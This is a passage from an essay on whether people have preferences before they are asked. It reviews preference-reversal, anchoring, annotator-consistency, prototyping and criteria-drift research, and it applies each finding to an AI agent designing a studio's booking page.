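Christian Schubert, another critic, proposed that people need opportunities to learn new preferences more than opportunities to satisfy the ones they have. Sugden answered that most people doing their weekly shopping would rather go to a well-stocked supermarket than to a niche shop full of things they had never tried. His answer is convincing about groceries, but the owner is closer to the niche shopper because she has never had a booking page before, and so are most people discussed in this debate. Sugden could reply that a free choice of pages includes the chance to try each one, which is easy when an AI agent builds them.

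A person who wants fewer options is a harder case. Mitrouchev discusses Sugden's example of Jane, who can have fruit or cake today and wants to make sure she can have only fruit tomorrow. The criterion ranks the menu with cake higher, although Jane has asked for the cake to be removed. Similarly, the owner might ask the agent to ignore any redesign she requests after midnight. Sugden concedes that the criterion may need amending for such cases, but thinks they are exceptional.

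*Taking psychology seriously* welcomes the criterion as a step forward but argues that it draws too little on psychology. Sugden responds to such criticism by arguing that people who want to feel competent and in control can use their opportunities to pursue those feelings, for example by taking a more interesting job for less pay. An owner could likewise choose to build part of the page herself, as long as the agent leaves her that option.

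### Who chooses the standards?

All these proposals face the objection that somebody has to decide what a good assistant does, how much influence is too much and which options to offer. If developers decide, they impose their own values. If they ask the public, the answers may depend on the question, just as the owner's did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how this could happen in a survey about an AI system that writes copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy the system, but reject it when asked for an overall judgement that includes the law and the writers' interests.

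Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the people affected should negotiate the standards. In the copyright case, writers might get a veto, even if most users disagreed. Where real negotiation is impractical, an AI system could follow the standards people would agree to if they negotiated. This has the same difficulty as idealised preferences, because the result depends on what the system assumes about the negotiation.

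A better reply is that people can agree on standards without agreeing on outcomes. An owner who wants P and an owner who wants W can both accept that the agent should not invent figures about full classes, and they can judge this without having to imagine using a page. Standards are also public, so other people can criticise them and developers can revise them. They may still be constructed, but with more time and scrutiny than the owner had when she clicked through two drafts. Neither Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nor Kanwal and Tran test whether this makes standards more stable.

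Sugden would also check whether people agree that they make the mistakes a standard is supposed to protect them from. Most people will admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they have reason to accept a regulator that makes companies display the important clauses. But car buyers may not believe that they give fuel costs too little attention, and if they don't, nobody can justify fuel-economy rules to them as correcting their mistakes. The agent could apply the same check by asking the owner whether good-looking drafts tend to sway her. If she says yes, it can offer to make all its drafts equally plain. If she says no, it should not secretly discount her choices. Her answer is elicited too, but she can see what the agent will do with it and change her mind.

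### The booking page without a target ranking

A good assistant would ask for her reasons, tell her that a waiting list takes some work to run, and leave W up because she chose it with both pages in front of her. It would also consider the students already in the queue. The agent can do all this without combining "P over W", "W over P" and "glad of W" into a score. Kanwal and Tran would want to know whether her beliefs about full classes became more accurate, and how far her preferences moved compared with how far another designer's drafts would have moved them. On Sugden's criterion, the agent should add the switch.

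These three answers are compatible, and all rule out taking W down against her wishes, which the agent might have done on the first view. The agent also doesn't need to determine which of her answers was correct, because it can serve her well even if none was.

But the owner's preferences still matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant has to learn both what each user prefers and how to help given those preferences. "Be a good assistant" doesn't determine whether the page should have a waiting list, and even if the page has a switch, it must start on or off. If the owner is too busy to change it, the agent's guess about what she wants will decide which version of the page her students use.

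## Do preferences exist before people are asked?

If the studio owner already had a preference between the plain page and the one with a waiting list, the agent should try to find it. Otherwise, there was no preference to find until somebody asked her. For more than fifty years, psychologists and economists have studied whether people have preferences before they are asked, mostly using choices much simpler than a booking page. They usually test this by asking for the same preference in two equivalent ways and checking whether the answers agree.

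### The bets in Las Vegas

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran the best-known test on the floor of the Four Queens Casino. Slovic describes a typical pair of bets, in chips worth 25 cents each:

| | If you win | If you lose | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P bet (high probability) | 12 chips, 11 times in 12 | 24 chips, 1 time in 12 | +9 chips |
| $ bet (high payoff) | 79 chips, 2 times in 12 | 5 chips, 10 times in 12 | +9 chips |

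Each gambler chose one of the two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the $ bet higher 88% of the time. Those who had chosen the P bet still priced the $ bet higher 87% of the time, so knowing which bet someone had chosen was almost no help in predicting which one they would price higher.

People who answer like this can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a gambler prefers the P bet but values it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 15. An experimenter sells her the $ bet for 15 chips, lets her swap it for the P bet, and buys that back for 8. She is now 7 chips poorer and has no bet. Some people kept answering this way even when they lost money by it.

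The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result in 1979. They listed thirteen possible faults in the earlier studies, including that psychologists had run them, which might have made people behave strangely. In their own experiments, they paid people for good answers, let them say they had no preference and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Plott knew this evidence when he later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis.

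A reversal can come about in two ways. The gambler's preferences may go round in a circle, or her prices may not match her choices. To find out which, we can offer her a sum between her two prices, such as 12 chips:

- If she takes the 12 chips over the $ bet, her price of 15 for that bet was too high, judging by her own choice.
- If she would rather have the P bet than the 12 chips, her price of 8 was too low.
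- If neither is true, she prefers the $ bet to 12 chips, 12 chips to the P bet, and the P bet to the $ bet, which is a circle.

In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed only 10% of the preference reversals they studied to circular preferences. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, where choosing and pricing led to different rankings. In nearly two thirds of all the reversals, people had overpriced the $ bet.

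They explain the reversals by suggesting that a question about money draws attention to the amounts of money in the bet. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this in another 1990 study. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week of free cinema tickets instead of cash. Reversals also occur without gambling. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

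The diagnosis of "overpricing" shows that people's choices and prices disagree, but not which of the two is wrong. Slovic warns against concluding that the choices were right and the prices wrong, because "overpricing" only means that the price was too high compared with the choice. Somebody who trusted the prices could just as well say that people choose badly.

Two later experiments did make the reversals disappear. Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) had people trade in markets where they made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. This is the best evidence here for Plott's hypothesis. But someone who loses money by contradicting herself can become consistent by lowering one price, raising the other or changing her choice, so her consistency doesn't show which answer, if any, she had in mind at the start.

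### Prices that follow a random number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed that people can be consistent about a value that is arbitrary. They offered 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could commit them to buying a product.

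The 20% of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest numbers would pay $16. But more than 95% of all students valued the keyboard above a trackball. They knew which product they wanted more, even though a meaningless number strongly influenced how much they would pay for either.

The students may have been trying to guess the shop price. So Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which nobody sells and which people could hear before naming a price. After listening to it through headphones for 30 seconds, one group considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and another group considered the same question for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing it for various lengths of time. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60,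 and this gap did not close over nine rounds. Yet people's prices were consistent with each other, rising with the length of the noise from 28 cents for ten seconds to 49 for thirty and 66 for a minute.

Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. They propose that people start with a wide range of acceptable prices, and that their first answer becomes a precedent. A student who has just agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine can hardly offer less for a better one.

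Another experiment tested this explanation with 44 students, who heard three different noises. One group considered 10 cents for the first noise, 50 for the second and 90 for the third, and the other group considered the same sums in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had seen all three sums, but the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and the group that started at 90 asked for 63. The first sum therefore had more influence than the most recent one, although it had come with a different noise.

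Ariely and colleagues also had groups of six to eight people bid against each other to earn money by listening to noises. Bids within each group became more alike, but groups that began with 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents per noise, while groups that began with a dollar earned 59 cents. A market can therefore bring people to agree on a value that none of them held beforehand. Feedback and penalties might have had the same effect, so the disappearance of preference reversals is weaker evidence that people discovered preferences they already had.

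### How well these results have held up

In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who considered 50 cents asked for 29% more than those who considered 10 cents. This was about half the original difference, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.25). The gap also vanished if the researchers left the few answers above a dollar as they were, instead of counting them as 101 cents.

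Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, that the Bologna experiment was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Nearly half of its prices were 10 cents or less. Prices that low can't fall much further in response to a number, and small differences disappear when people round to the nearest five cents. Maniadis and colleagues themselves warned against drawing firm conclusions from one small experiment.

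Larger studies of consumer products give a clearer answer. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) ran three new experiments and combined their results with earlier ones. On average, each extra dollar in the random number raised what people would pay by 23 cents. This effect is smaller than in the original study, but still large for a number that should have no effect. The exception was a 2012 study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, which found no effect for any of six products, and Yoon and colleagues could not fully explain why. They also note that experiments in real shopping situations have found weak effects or none.

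The random number had more influence when it fell among prices that people would seriously consider. In one experiment, most of the students would pay between $25 and $75 for a keyboard, so seeing one of these sums rather than the other affected their answers. About nine in ten would pay no more than $25 for a box of chocolates, so both sums were too high to have as much effect. This suggests that people have a range of prices in mind before anyone asks, and that the question affects where in that range they answer.

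The replications deserve more weight than the original numbers. Maniadis and colleagues report that the data from the original noise experiment are lost, so nobody can check them. Independent replication also matters because a 2002 paper on deadlines by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch was retracted in 2026, after signs of data tampering were discovered, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. Uri, Joe and Leif (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, describe what they consider evidence of fraud. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, accepts that the data in the deadlines paper contained serious anomalies and says that the surviving records aren't enough to resolve the questions about them. The retraction covers none of Ariely's work on how preferences form.

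### Would you pay, or should we pay you?

These results are mostly about prices, and rankings may be steadier. In one of the noise experiments, 90 students also ranked the noise among other annoyances. On average, they placed it between missing a bus by a few seconds and finding they had bought spoiled milk, and the random number had no detectable effect on where they placed it. An agent could conclude that it should trust people's rankings and ignore the prices they give.

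However, rankings can also depend on which question people are asked first. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked half of 146 students whether they would pay $2 to attend a poetry reading by their professor, Ariely, and the other half whether they would attend if they were paid $2. All the students then learned that the reading was free. Of those who had been asked about paying, 35% wanted to hear the time and place, compared with 8% of those who had been asked about being paid.

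Perhaps the students took the question as a hint about how good the reading would be. In a later version, 81 students first heard a minute of the poetry. They could also see both questions on the page, and knew that the last digit of their social security number determined which one they answered. The groups still differed, with 49% of one and 9% of the other willing to attend for free.

These are small studies, and Ariely and colleagues deliberately picked an experience that people could see as either a treat or a chore. No question would make many students look forward to something clearly unpleasant, such as a toothache. But a waiting list on a booking page is ambiguous in much the same way as the poetry reading. An owner may see it as a benefit after considering whether to pay extra for it, or as a burden after considering a discount for accepting it.

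### How preferences settle

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) take a middle position in *Constructing Stable Preferences*. They think that people who are new to something construct their preferences, which then become stable with experience. For example, a first-time parent buying a pushchair doesn't know whether a heavy one is reassuringly solid or just hard to push, but has a firm opinion after carrying one up the stairs every day.

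They tested this with 84 students and another set of unpleasant noises, which differed in loudness, length and the number of points that students earned by listening. The students began in one of four ways:

- Some only read descriptions of the noises.
- Some read the descriptions and heard the noises.
- Some made easy choices, where one noise was exactly like the other but earned fewer points.
- Some made hard choices, such as whether to accept a louder noise for more points.

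Everyone then made 45 hard choices and rated the noises. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice contradicted the final ratings. Students who had begun by reading about the noises and hearing them contradicted their ratings in 35% of their early choices and 21% of their last ones. Random guessing would have produced contradictions 50% of the time. So these students' preferences settled within about an hour of first hearing the noises.

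Students who had started with hard choices were more consistent than those who had started with easy ones, but the difference in total contradictions was not statistically significant. There is better evidence that the students who started with easy choices were the surest of their preferences, although they were no more consistent than the others. People's confidence can therefore be a poor guide to how settled their preferences are. If the agent shows the owner one good page and one obviously bad one, she will probably feel sure of her choice without having learned much about what she wants.

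In another study, 39 students chose one of three microwave ovens in each of twelve rounds. Their choices contradicted the ratings they gave at the end 60% of the time in the first six rounds and 49% of the time in the last six. Random choices would contradict the ratings about 67% of the time. Practice made the students more consistent, but their later choices were still closer to random than to fully consistent.

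Hoeffler and Ariely also point out that tastes can change as they settle. Most people start with light, sweet beers and come to like bitter ones. Beginners who later develop a stable preference for bitter beer would therefore not have discovered it just by thinking harder.

### Stopping before everything is known

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, avoided the question of whether true preferences exist by assigning preferences to participants. In their online game, 646 people spent a small income each round on bread and on fruits with made-up names. Players knew that bread was worth 65 points per unit. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80, but players saw only a rough guess until they bought some and learned its exact value. At the end, the researchers converted everyone's points into money.

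This makes it possible to check whether people who have settled on a choice have found the best one, which nobody can do in ordinary life. Players often hadn't found it. By the end of 20 rounds, they had tried about 87% of the goods on average, and only half had tried everything. Most had stopped looking, with 86% buying nothing new in the last three rounds.

Suppose a fruit is worth 78 points but a player guesses 55. Trying it seems to lose 10 points compared with buying bread, so the player may never try it and will miss out on 13 points per unit for the rest of the game. If the player guesses 78 and the true value is 55, they try the fruit once, are disappointed and go back to bread. People therefore correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. After 20 rounds, players' guesses about the fruits they had never tried were about 15 points too low on average.

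This reduced players' earnings only slightly in the game. In the twentieth round, they earned 95% of what they could have earned if they had known every value. Delaney and colleagues expect larger losses when people choose a house or a job, because they can't try a small amount first. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) reaches similar conclusions with a mathematical model, in which choices eventually become stable but don't necessarily match the person's true preferences. People are less likely to learn their preferences if they are poor, impatient or afraid of risk, or if the things they are choosing between are rare, expensive or unattractive at first sight.

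Neither the game nor the theory is evidence that real people have true preferences, because both assume it. They show that even somebody who accepts the first view completely has no right to treat a stable choice as the true one. The earlier experiments give other reasons for caution. Suppose the owner has asked to keep the waiting list every month for a year:

| How her choice may have settled | What might change it |
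| --- | --- |
| She has used both pages and likes this one better | Very little, unless her classes change |
| She said yes once and has stuck to that answer | A reminder of why she said yes, followed by a fresh comparison |
| She has never used the plain page | A month with the plain page |
| Changing her answer was a lot of trouble | An easy way to switch |

The agent's records would look the same in all four cases, even after another year of watching her. To tell the cases apart, the agent would have to offer her something new.

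### What annotators' ratings contain

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to the ratings that developers use to train AI systems. They divide annotators' responses into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes:** the annotator has no view, but answers because the task requires an answer.
- **Constructed preferences:** the annotator forms a view from whatever seems important at the time.
- **Measurement artifacts:** the response comes from a fault in the task or from misreading it.
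- **Genuine preferences:** the response reflects what the annotator really values, even if the view isn't fully settled.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave answers that were barely related. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results greatly.

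Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to help developers find out which kind of response they are dealing with. Developers can ask for the same rating on another day, change the wording, change the order of the options, or compare the annotator's answers to different questions about the same value. But even an annotator who passes all four tests may have misunderstood the task. If one annotator thinks "helpful" means informative and another thinks it means comforting, both can be consistent while rating different things.

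Most datasets can't support these tests because annotators rarely see the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two exceptions, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people rate replies from AI systems, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

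They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where someone had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and one case as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either fair or evasive. Another annotator gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt, and probably hadn't read it properly the first time.

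These percentages describe only ratings that had already turned out to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' opinion of the content. They call an inconsistent rating a non-attitude if they see nothing in the reply that anybody could have a preference about, so all the inconsistent ratings of greetings and the like predictably ended up in that group.

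PluriHarms compared ratings of requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different technical language. But only three pairs of requests were close enough in meaning to compare, so the percentages could be quite different for other requests.

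### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

Annotators' inconsistency did not average out in PluriHarms. The more consistent half rated requests an average of 13 points more harmful than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. A developer who uses these verdicts to decide what a model should refuse would therefore get a noticeably different model depending on whether they removed those annotators, a choice most users will never hear about.

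The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. An annotator who gives every request a harm rating of 95 or more is severe, and is also very consistent because scores in that range can't differ much. Such annotators may account for part of the link between consistency and severity. If so, removing inconsistent annotators could remove some who were trying to distinguish mild cases from serious ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering improves the reward models that developers train on such data.

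They also found that age, politics, personality and similar traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't solve the problem by hiring different people. Carelessness explains some of the inconsistency, as with the annotator who missed the repeated prompt. But some annotators who passed attention checks and did well on clear cases were also inconsistent.

### No preference, or a bad question?

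When somebody gives the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 points, the inconsistency may come from the question rather than from a lack of preference. A score out of 100 has the same problem as a price for an unpleasant noise, because the annotator has to make up a scale before using it. They might consistently prefer a friendly greeting to a rude one and still have no idea whether the friendly one should get 50 or 100. The 1979 ratings of deaths showed the same pattern.

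The best way to find out whether an annotator already had a preference is to change the question. If their scores for two replies are unstable but they always pick the same one in a side-by-side comparison, the scale was the problem. If they choose "no preference" whenever that is an option, they probably had none. For the reply about Kanye, a developer could ask separately whether it is balanced and whether it answers the question. An annotator who gives the same two answers on different days has stable views about both and is only unsure how much each should count.

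That last kind of uncertainty doesn't go away with better wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if somebody prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train a model on this as a weak preference, as the Bradley-Terry formula would. They object that the formula does the same when the annotator is answering at random or reacting to something irrelevant, such as which reply came first. A developer can detect an order effect only if the data include both orders.

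Each experiment showed that a particular way of asking failed to find a preference, which doesn't prove that the person had none. Someone who believes in hidden preferences can always hope that the next question will find one. After enough failures, that hope has no practical value for an agent that has to build a page by a deadline.

### Familiar, new and value-laden choices

For familiar things, people usually have a ranking before anybody asks. Nearly all the business students preferred the keyboard to the trackball, whatever their social security number. The first view works well here, as long as the agent asks for comparisons and doesn't take prices or scores literally. The owner can say straight away that she would rather teach than answer the phone, and would probably say the same next week. Her answer to "how much is a quiet hour worth to you?" would be much less reliable.

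When something is new, people may start with only a rough idea of what is acceptable, and the first question can have a lasting effect on their answers. The second view describes this better. Practice with real trade-offs makes people more consistent, but that consistency partly depends on where they started and which options they never tried. An agent that helps many studio owners could check for this by varying the first question it asks them. If owners who first hear about the benefits of waiting lists still prefer them a year later, and owners who first hear about the drawbacks still don't, the agent has learned more about the effect of its first question than about the owners' own preferences.

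Choices about values are harder still. People may feel strongly about honesty and fairness and agree on the clear cases, but be unsure what to do when the two conflict. Practice also helps less. A gambler who contradicts herself loses chips, but an annotator who scores a controversial reply 87 one day and 54 the next never finds out that anything went wrong. Suppose the agent asks the owner whether to charge students who miss a class. She might say yes when she thinks of the people on the waiting list, and no when she thinks of a student with a sick child. Asking her ten more times would tell the agent how often she thinks of each, but she would still have to decide which matters more.

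## Does seeing a working version improve what people ask for?

Software developers had the studio owner's problem long before AI agents existed. A client describes a program, a team spends months building it, and the client then asks for something else. Some developers try to prevent this by writing better descriptions, while others build something quickly and let the client react to it.

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) makes the best-known argument for building something quickly. Brooks thought deciding exactly what to build was the hardest part of making software, and that clients usually don't know which questions they need to answer. Even "make it work like our old paper system" is too simple, because nobody wants exactly that. He concluded that no client, even with an engineer's help, can specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. So he recommended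 prototypes, which perform the main functions of the planned program but usually ignore exceptions and invalid input.

Brooks argued from experience and gave no data. His reasons are mostly about what clients fail to foresee, although his statement that the client "does not know what he wants" sounds like the second view. He wrote that clients haven't thought about the problem in enough detail and find it hard to imagine how a complex program will behave. Someone with fully settled preferences could have both difficulties.

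### Three reasons why a request changes

Suppose the owner asks for the plain page P and later asks for W, the one with a waiting list. At least three things could have happened in between:

| What happened | Cause | Would an earlier draft have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She tried both pages and found she liked the idea of a queue, about which she had had no view | A preference formed | Yes |
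| She noticed that most of her classes fill up | She learned a fact | Yes, but so would her booking records |
| Her landlord closed the larger room, so her classes now fill up | The world changed | No |

Only the new liking for queues is a constructed preference. In practice the causes overlap, because learning a fact often leads people to form a preference about it.

Brooks also describes requests that change because prices change. In the 1950s and 1960s, companies refused to buy ready-made payroll programs because their needs were too specialised, but by the 1980s they were buying them. He thought neither the programs nor the needs had changed much. A company that had paid $2 million for a computer could afford another $250,000 for its own payroll program, but one that had paid $50,000 could not, so it adapted its payroll to a ready-made program. These companies gave up a requirement that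 had seemed firm, though they may have wanted the same thing throughout.

Most project records don't separate these causes. In *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of the evidence on both approaches, Kwan and Berry describe an Australian software centre that counted changes to one project's requirements. There were 2 changes during requirements analysis, 37 during design, 31 during coding and 7 during testing, but the count doesn't show why the requirements changed.

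Sometimes the developer is the one who has learned something. Kwan and Berry describe a student, Lihua Ou, who built a drawing program for Berry. He had used earlier prototypes and knew what he wanted, yet she wrote eleven versions of the user's manual that served as the specification, some with extensive changes. His preferences apparently stayed the same while she found out what they were. The manual took nearly five months instead of two, but coding and testing then went so quickly that she finished on time.

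### Seven student teams

In 1982, Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt ran an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, which they published in 1984. Seven student teams had ten weeks to build the same program, a tool for estimating the cost of software projects. Four teams had to write down the requirements and the design first. The other three had to demonstrate a prototype about halfway through. The course leaders gave feedback along the way and scored the finished programs from 0 to 10. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, report these averages:

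| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Hours of work per team | 584 | 325 |
| Functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 |

The prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code and spent about 45% less time. Their programs were easier to use and learn, but did less and crashed or lost data more easily. The scores for these four qualities add up to about 18.2 for both groups, so if the criteria count equally, neither method produced better programs overall. The specifying teams also produced more coherent designs.

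One reason for the difference in size may be that written requests take little effort to make. According to Kwan and Berry, a specifying team would welcome a new feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would promise it only if there was time. Building something may therefore improve requests by showing how much work they require.

Seven teams is a very small sample. If the method made no difference, the three prototyping teams would still have a 1 in 35 chance of taking the top three places for ease of use, because there are 35 ways to divide seven teams into a group of three and a group of four. Even that result would be only moderate evidence that the method mattered, and the averages don't show whether it occurred.

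The groups also differed from the start. The prototyping teams averaged 53 months of programming experience and the specifying teams 36. They were also smaller, with seven people in three teams compared with eleven in four. Per person, prototyping took about 139 hours and specifying about 212, so prototyping took 34% less time instead of 45% less. Differences between individual programmers can easily outweigh effects of this size. Kwan and Berry mention a 1965 experiment in which one programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience.

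The larger problem for the studio owner is that the experiment had no client who was still working out what they wanted. The calculations came from a published book, and the course leaders set the task and judged the results. The prototypes mainly helped students learn how to build a usable interface. This is some evidence that prototypes help the people building a program, but little evidence about whether they help the people asking for one.

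### Combining documents and prototypes

In 1990, Mathiassen and colleagues gave two teams at Aalborg University the same task and had them use both methods. The teams followed Boehm's spiral model, which divides a project into cycles. In each cycle, the team identifies the biggest risk and writes a document or builds a prototype to reduce it. For example, a team might build a menu to find out whether people understand it, or write a design to check whether two parts of the program will fit together.

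These teams averaged 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning. All four scores are higher than in the first experiment, but Mathiassen and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. The Aalborg students had better tools and fewer other courses, and they helped design and evaluate the experiment. They also worked longer, at 743 hours per team. Comparing the scores within each group is safer. Robustness was the prototyping teams' lowest score and the mixed teams' highest, which suggests that writing documents can help teams find problems they would miss by prototyping alone.

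Mathiassen and colleagues explain why each method needs the other. A written description simplifies a problem, so people can't be sure it matches reality. Trying things out reduces this uncertainty but produces more information than people can easily organize. After five drafts of a booking page, for example, the owner might have made twenty comments, some of them contradictory. A written list would help her see what she has asked for.

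### What company projects show

The evidence from real projects covers more teams, but nobody assigned the methods at random. In *Trade-offs between Productivity and Quality in Selecting Software Development Practices*, MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues (2003) surveyed managers of 29 Hewlett-Packard projects. They measured how early customers saw a prototype by how much of the finished program the prototype contained.

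In MacCormack and colleagues' statistical model, an application project that shows customers a prototype with 40% of the final functions has 35.6 customer-reported defects per month for every million lines of code. If the prototype has 20% of the functions, the figure is 26.0, and programmers' output rises from 18.1 to 26.5 lines a day. Projects with more complete written requirements were also more productive, but this link disappeared once the model included early prototypes and daily builds of the program. The researchers suggest that customers' early feedback can replace some of the information in a specification.

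It may also be easier to show a prototype early when the product is simple or the customer knows what they want. Neither defects nor lines of code measure whether customers got what they wanted, because a program without defects can still do the wrong thing.

An earlier study by MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti used a better measure. Kwan and Berry report that fourteen industry observers compared each of 29 products, from 17 internet companies, with similar ones. Products whose makers got market feedback earlier tended to be better. But the observers weren't customers who had asked for something. The market was also volatile, so companies may mostly have learned from early feedback how the world was changing.

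There is also evidence for careful preparation. Among 25 NASA projects, those that spent a larger share of their budget on studying the problem had smaller overruns. A project that spent 4% on this could cost 165% more than planned, while one that spent 23% could overrun by only 20%. Kwan and Berry point out that studying the problem may prevent mistakes or just produce more realistic estimates.

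They also describe a team that was planning a control system for power plants but repeatedly lacked the money to start building. The team used the delays to rewrite its requirements twice, and thought each version was clearly better than the last. People can therefore improve a request without seeing a working version. A prototype also gives people extra time and a reason to look again, which may account for some of its apparent benefit.

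### Standards that change during grading

AI developers have a similar problem when they judge a language model's outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automatic checks for them. EvalGen suggests criteria, such as a maximum length, and the developer marks some outputs as good or bad. The tool then selects the checks that best match these marks.

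Nine experienced developers tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. Their assigned task required a model to name up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, in each of 100 tweets and leave out hashtags. As the developers graded outputs, their criteria changed. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but revise them as they grade.

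Some developers added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake. Others changed what an existing criterion meant:

- Two developers at first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns.
- One developer wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" completely, while another was happy with "Nike" as long as the hashtag symbol was gone. A third was unsure about such cases and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

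The developers in the hashtag case had learned that tweets contain hashtags that are also names. They might have given a firm answer earlier if somebody had asked them about "#Nike". The proper-noun case is harder to interpret. The two developers may have realised that they had never wanted such a strict rule, or they may have lowered their standards to suit the model. If the model had made fewer mistakes, they might have kept the strict rule.

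One of these two also said twice that they had marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Such consistency resembles the way people stick to an arbitrary first price, and it makes standards look more stable than they are.

Criteria drift is a problem for any learner that ignores the order of the answers. Suppose a developer rejects an output with two proper nouns out of three early on and accepts a similar one later. A model that treats these marks as noisy reports of one fixed standard would infer that the developer is undecided about such outputs, though the developer may have been sure both times. Asking the developer to mark some of the early outputs again would show whether the standard had changed.

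Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, and a new model produces new outputs. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes their students make. But participants spent 40 minutes on a task that most of them had not chosen, which is weak evidence about what happens over months. The study also doesn't show that the later standards were better. When asked whether the final checks agreed with their marks, the developers gave an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

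### Criteria before and after seeing answers

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recorded people's criteria before and after they saw sample answers. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had received help with their diet or with maths. They read requests to a chatbot, such as one about eating with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from 2024 models and could revise their criteria or add new ones.

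They produced about as many criteria after reading the answers as before. Some of the later criteria responded to faults in the answers. For example, a dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. Others matched features that an answer already had. The dietitians and teachers wrote nothing about visual formatting at first, but after seeing the answers, the dietitians averaged 1.4 criteria about it and the teachers 1.8, including a request for a bulleted list.

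Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or overfitting, which means adapting too closely to the examples seen. A dietitian may always have preferred lists but not thought to say so, or may have asked for one only because the answer included one. Yet people who saw the same answers didn't all arrive at the same standards. After reading explanations of quadratic equations, one teacher wanted to leave out what the discriminant does, while another wanted more about its implications.

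When five language models did the same exercise, their later criteria mostly described what the answers already contained. Unlike people, the models didn't add criteria for missing content. If an agent used such a model to predict the owner's reaction to a draft, the prediction might include too much approval and too little about what the draft lacked.

The study had no group that revised its criteria without seeing answers, so some of the changes may have come from a second chance to think, as with the team planning the power plant system. The study also did not test whether answers that met the later criteria were more useful to patients or students.

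### When an AI agent builds the draft

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct programs from plain-language instructions. They have made working versions quick and easy to produce. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes people who ask for a program, try it and ask for changes, in cycles that last seconds or minutes instead of weeks. It argues that people refine their requirements by using each version.

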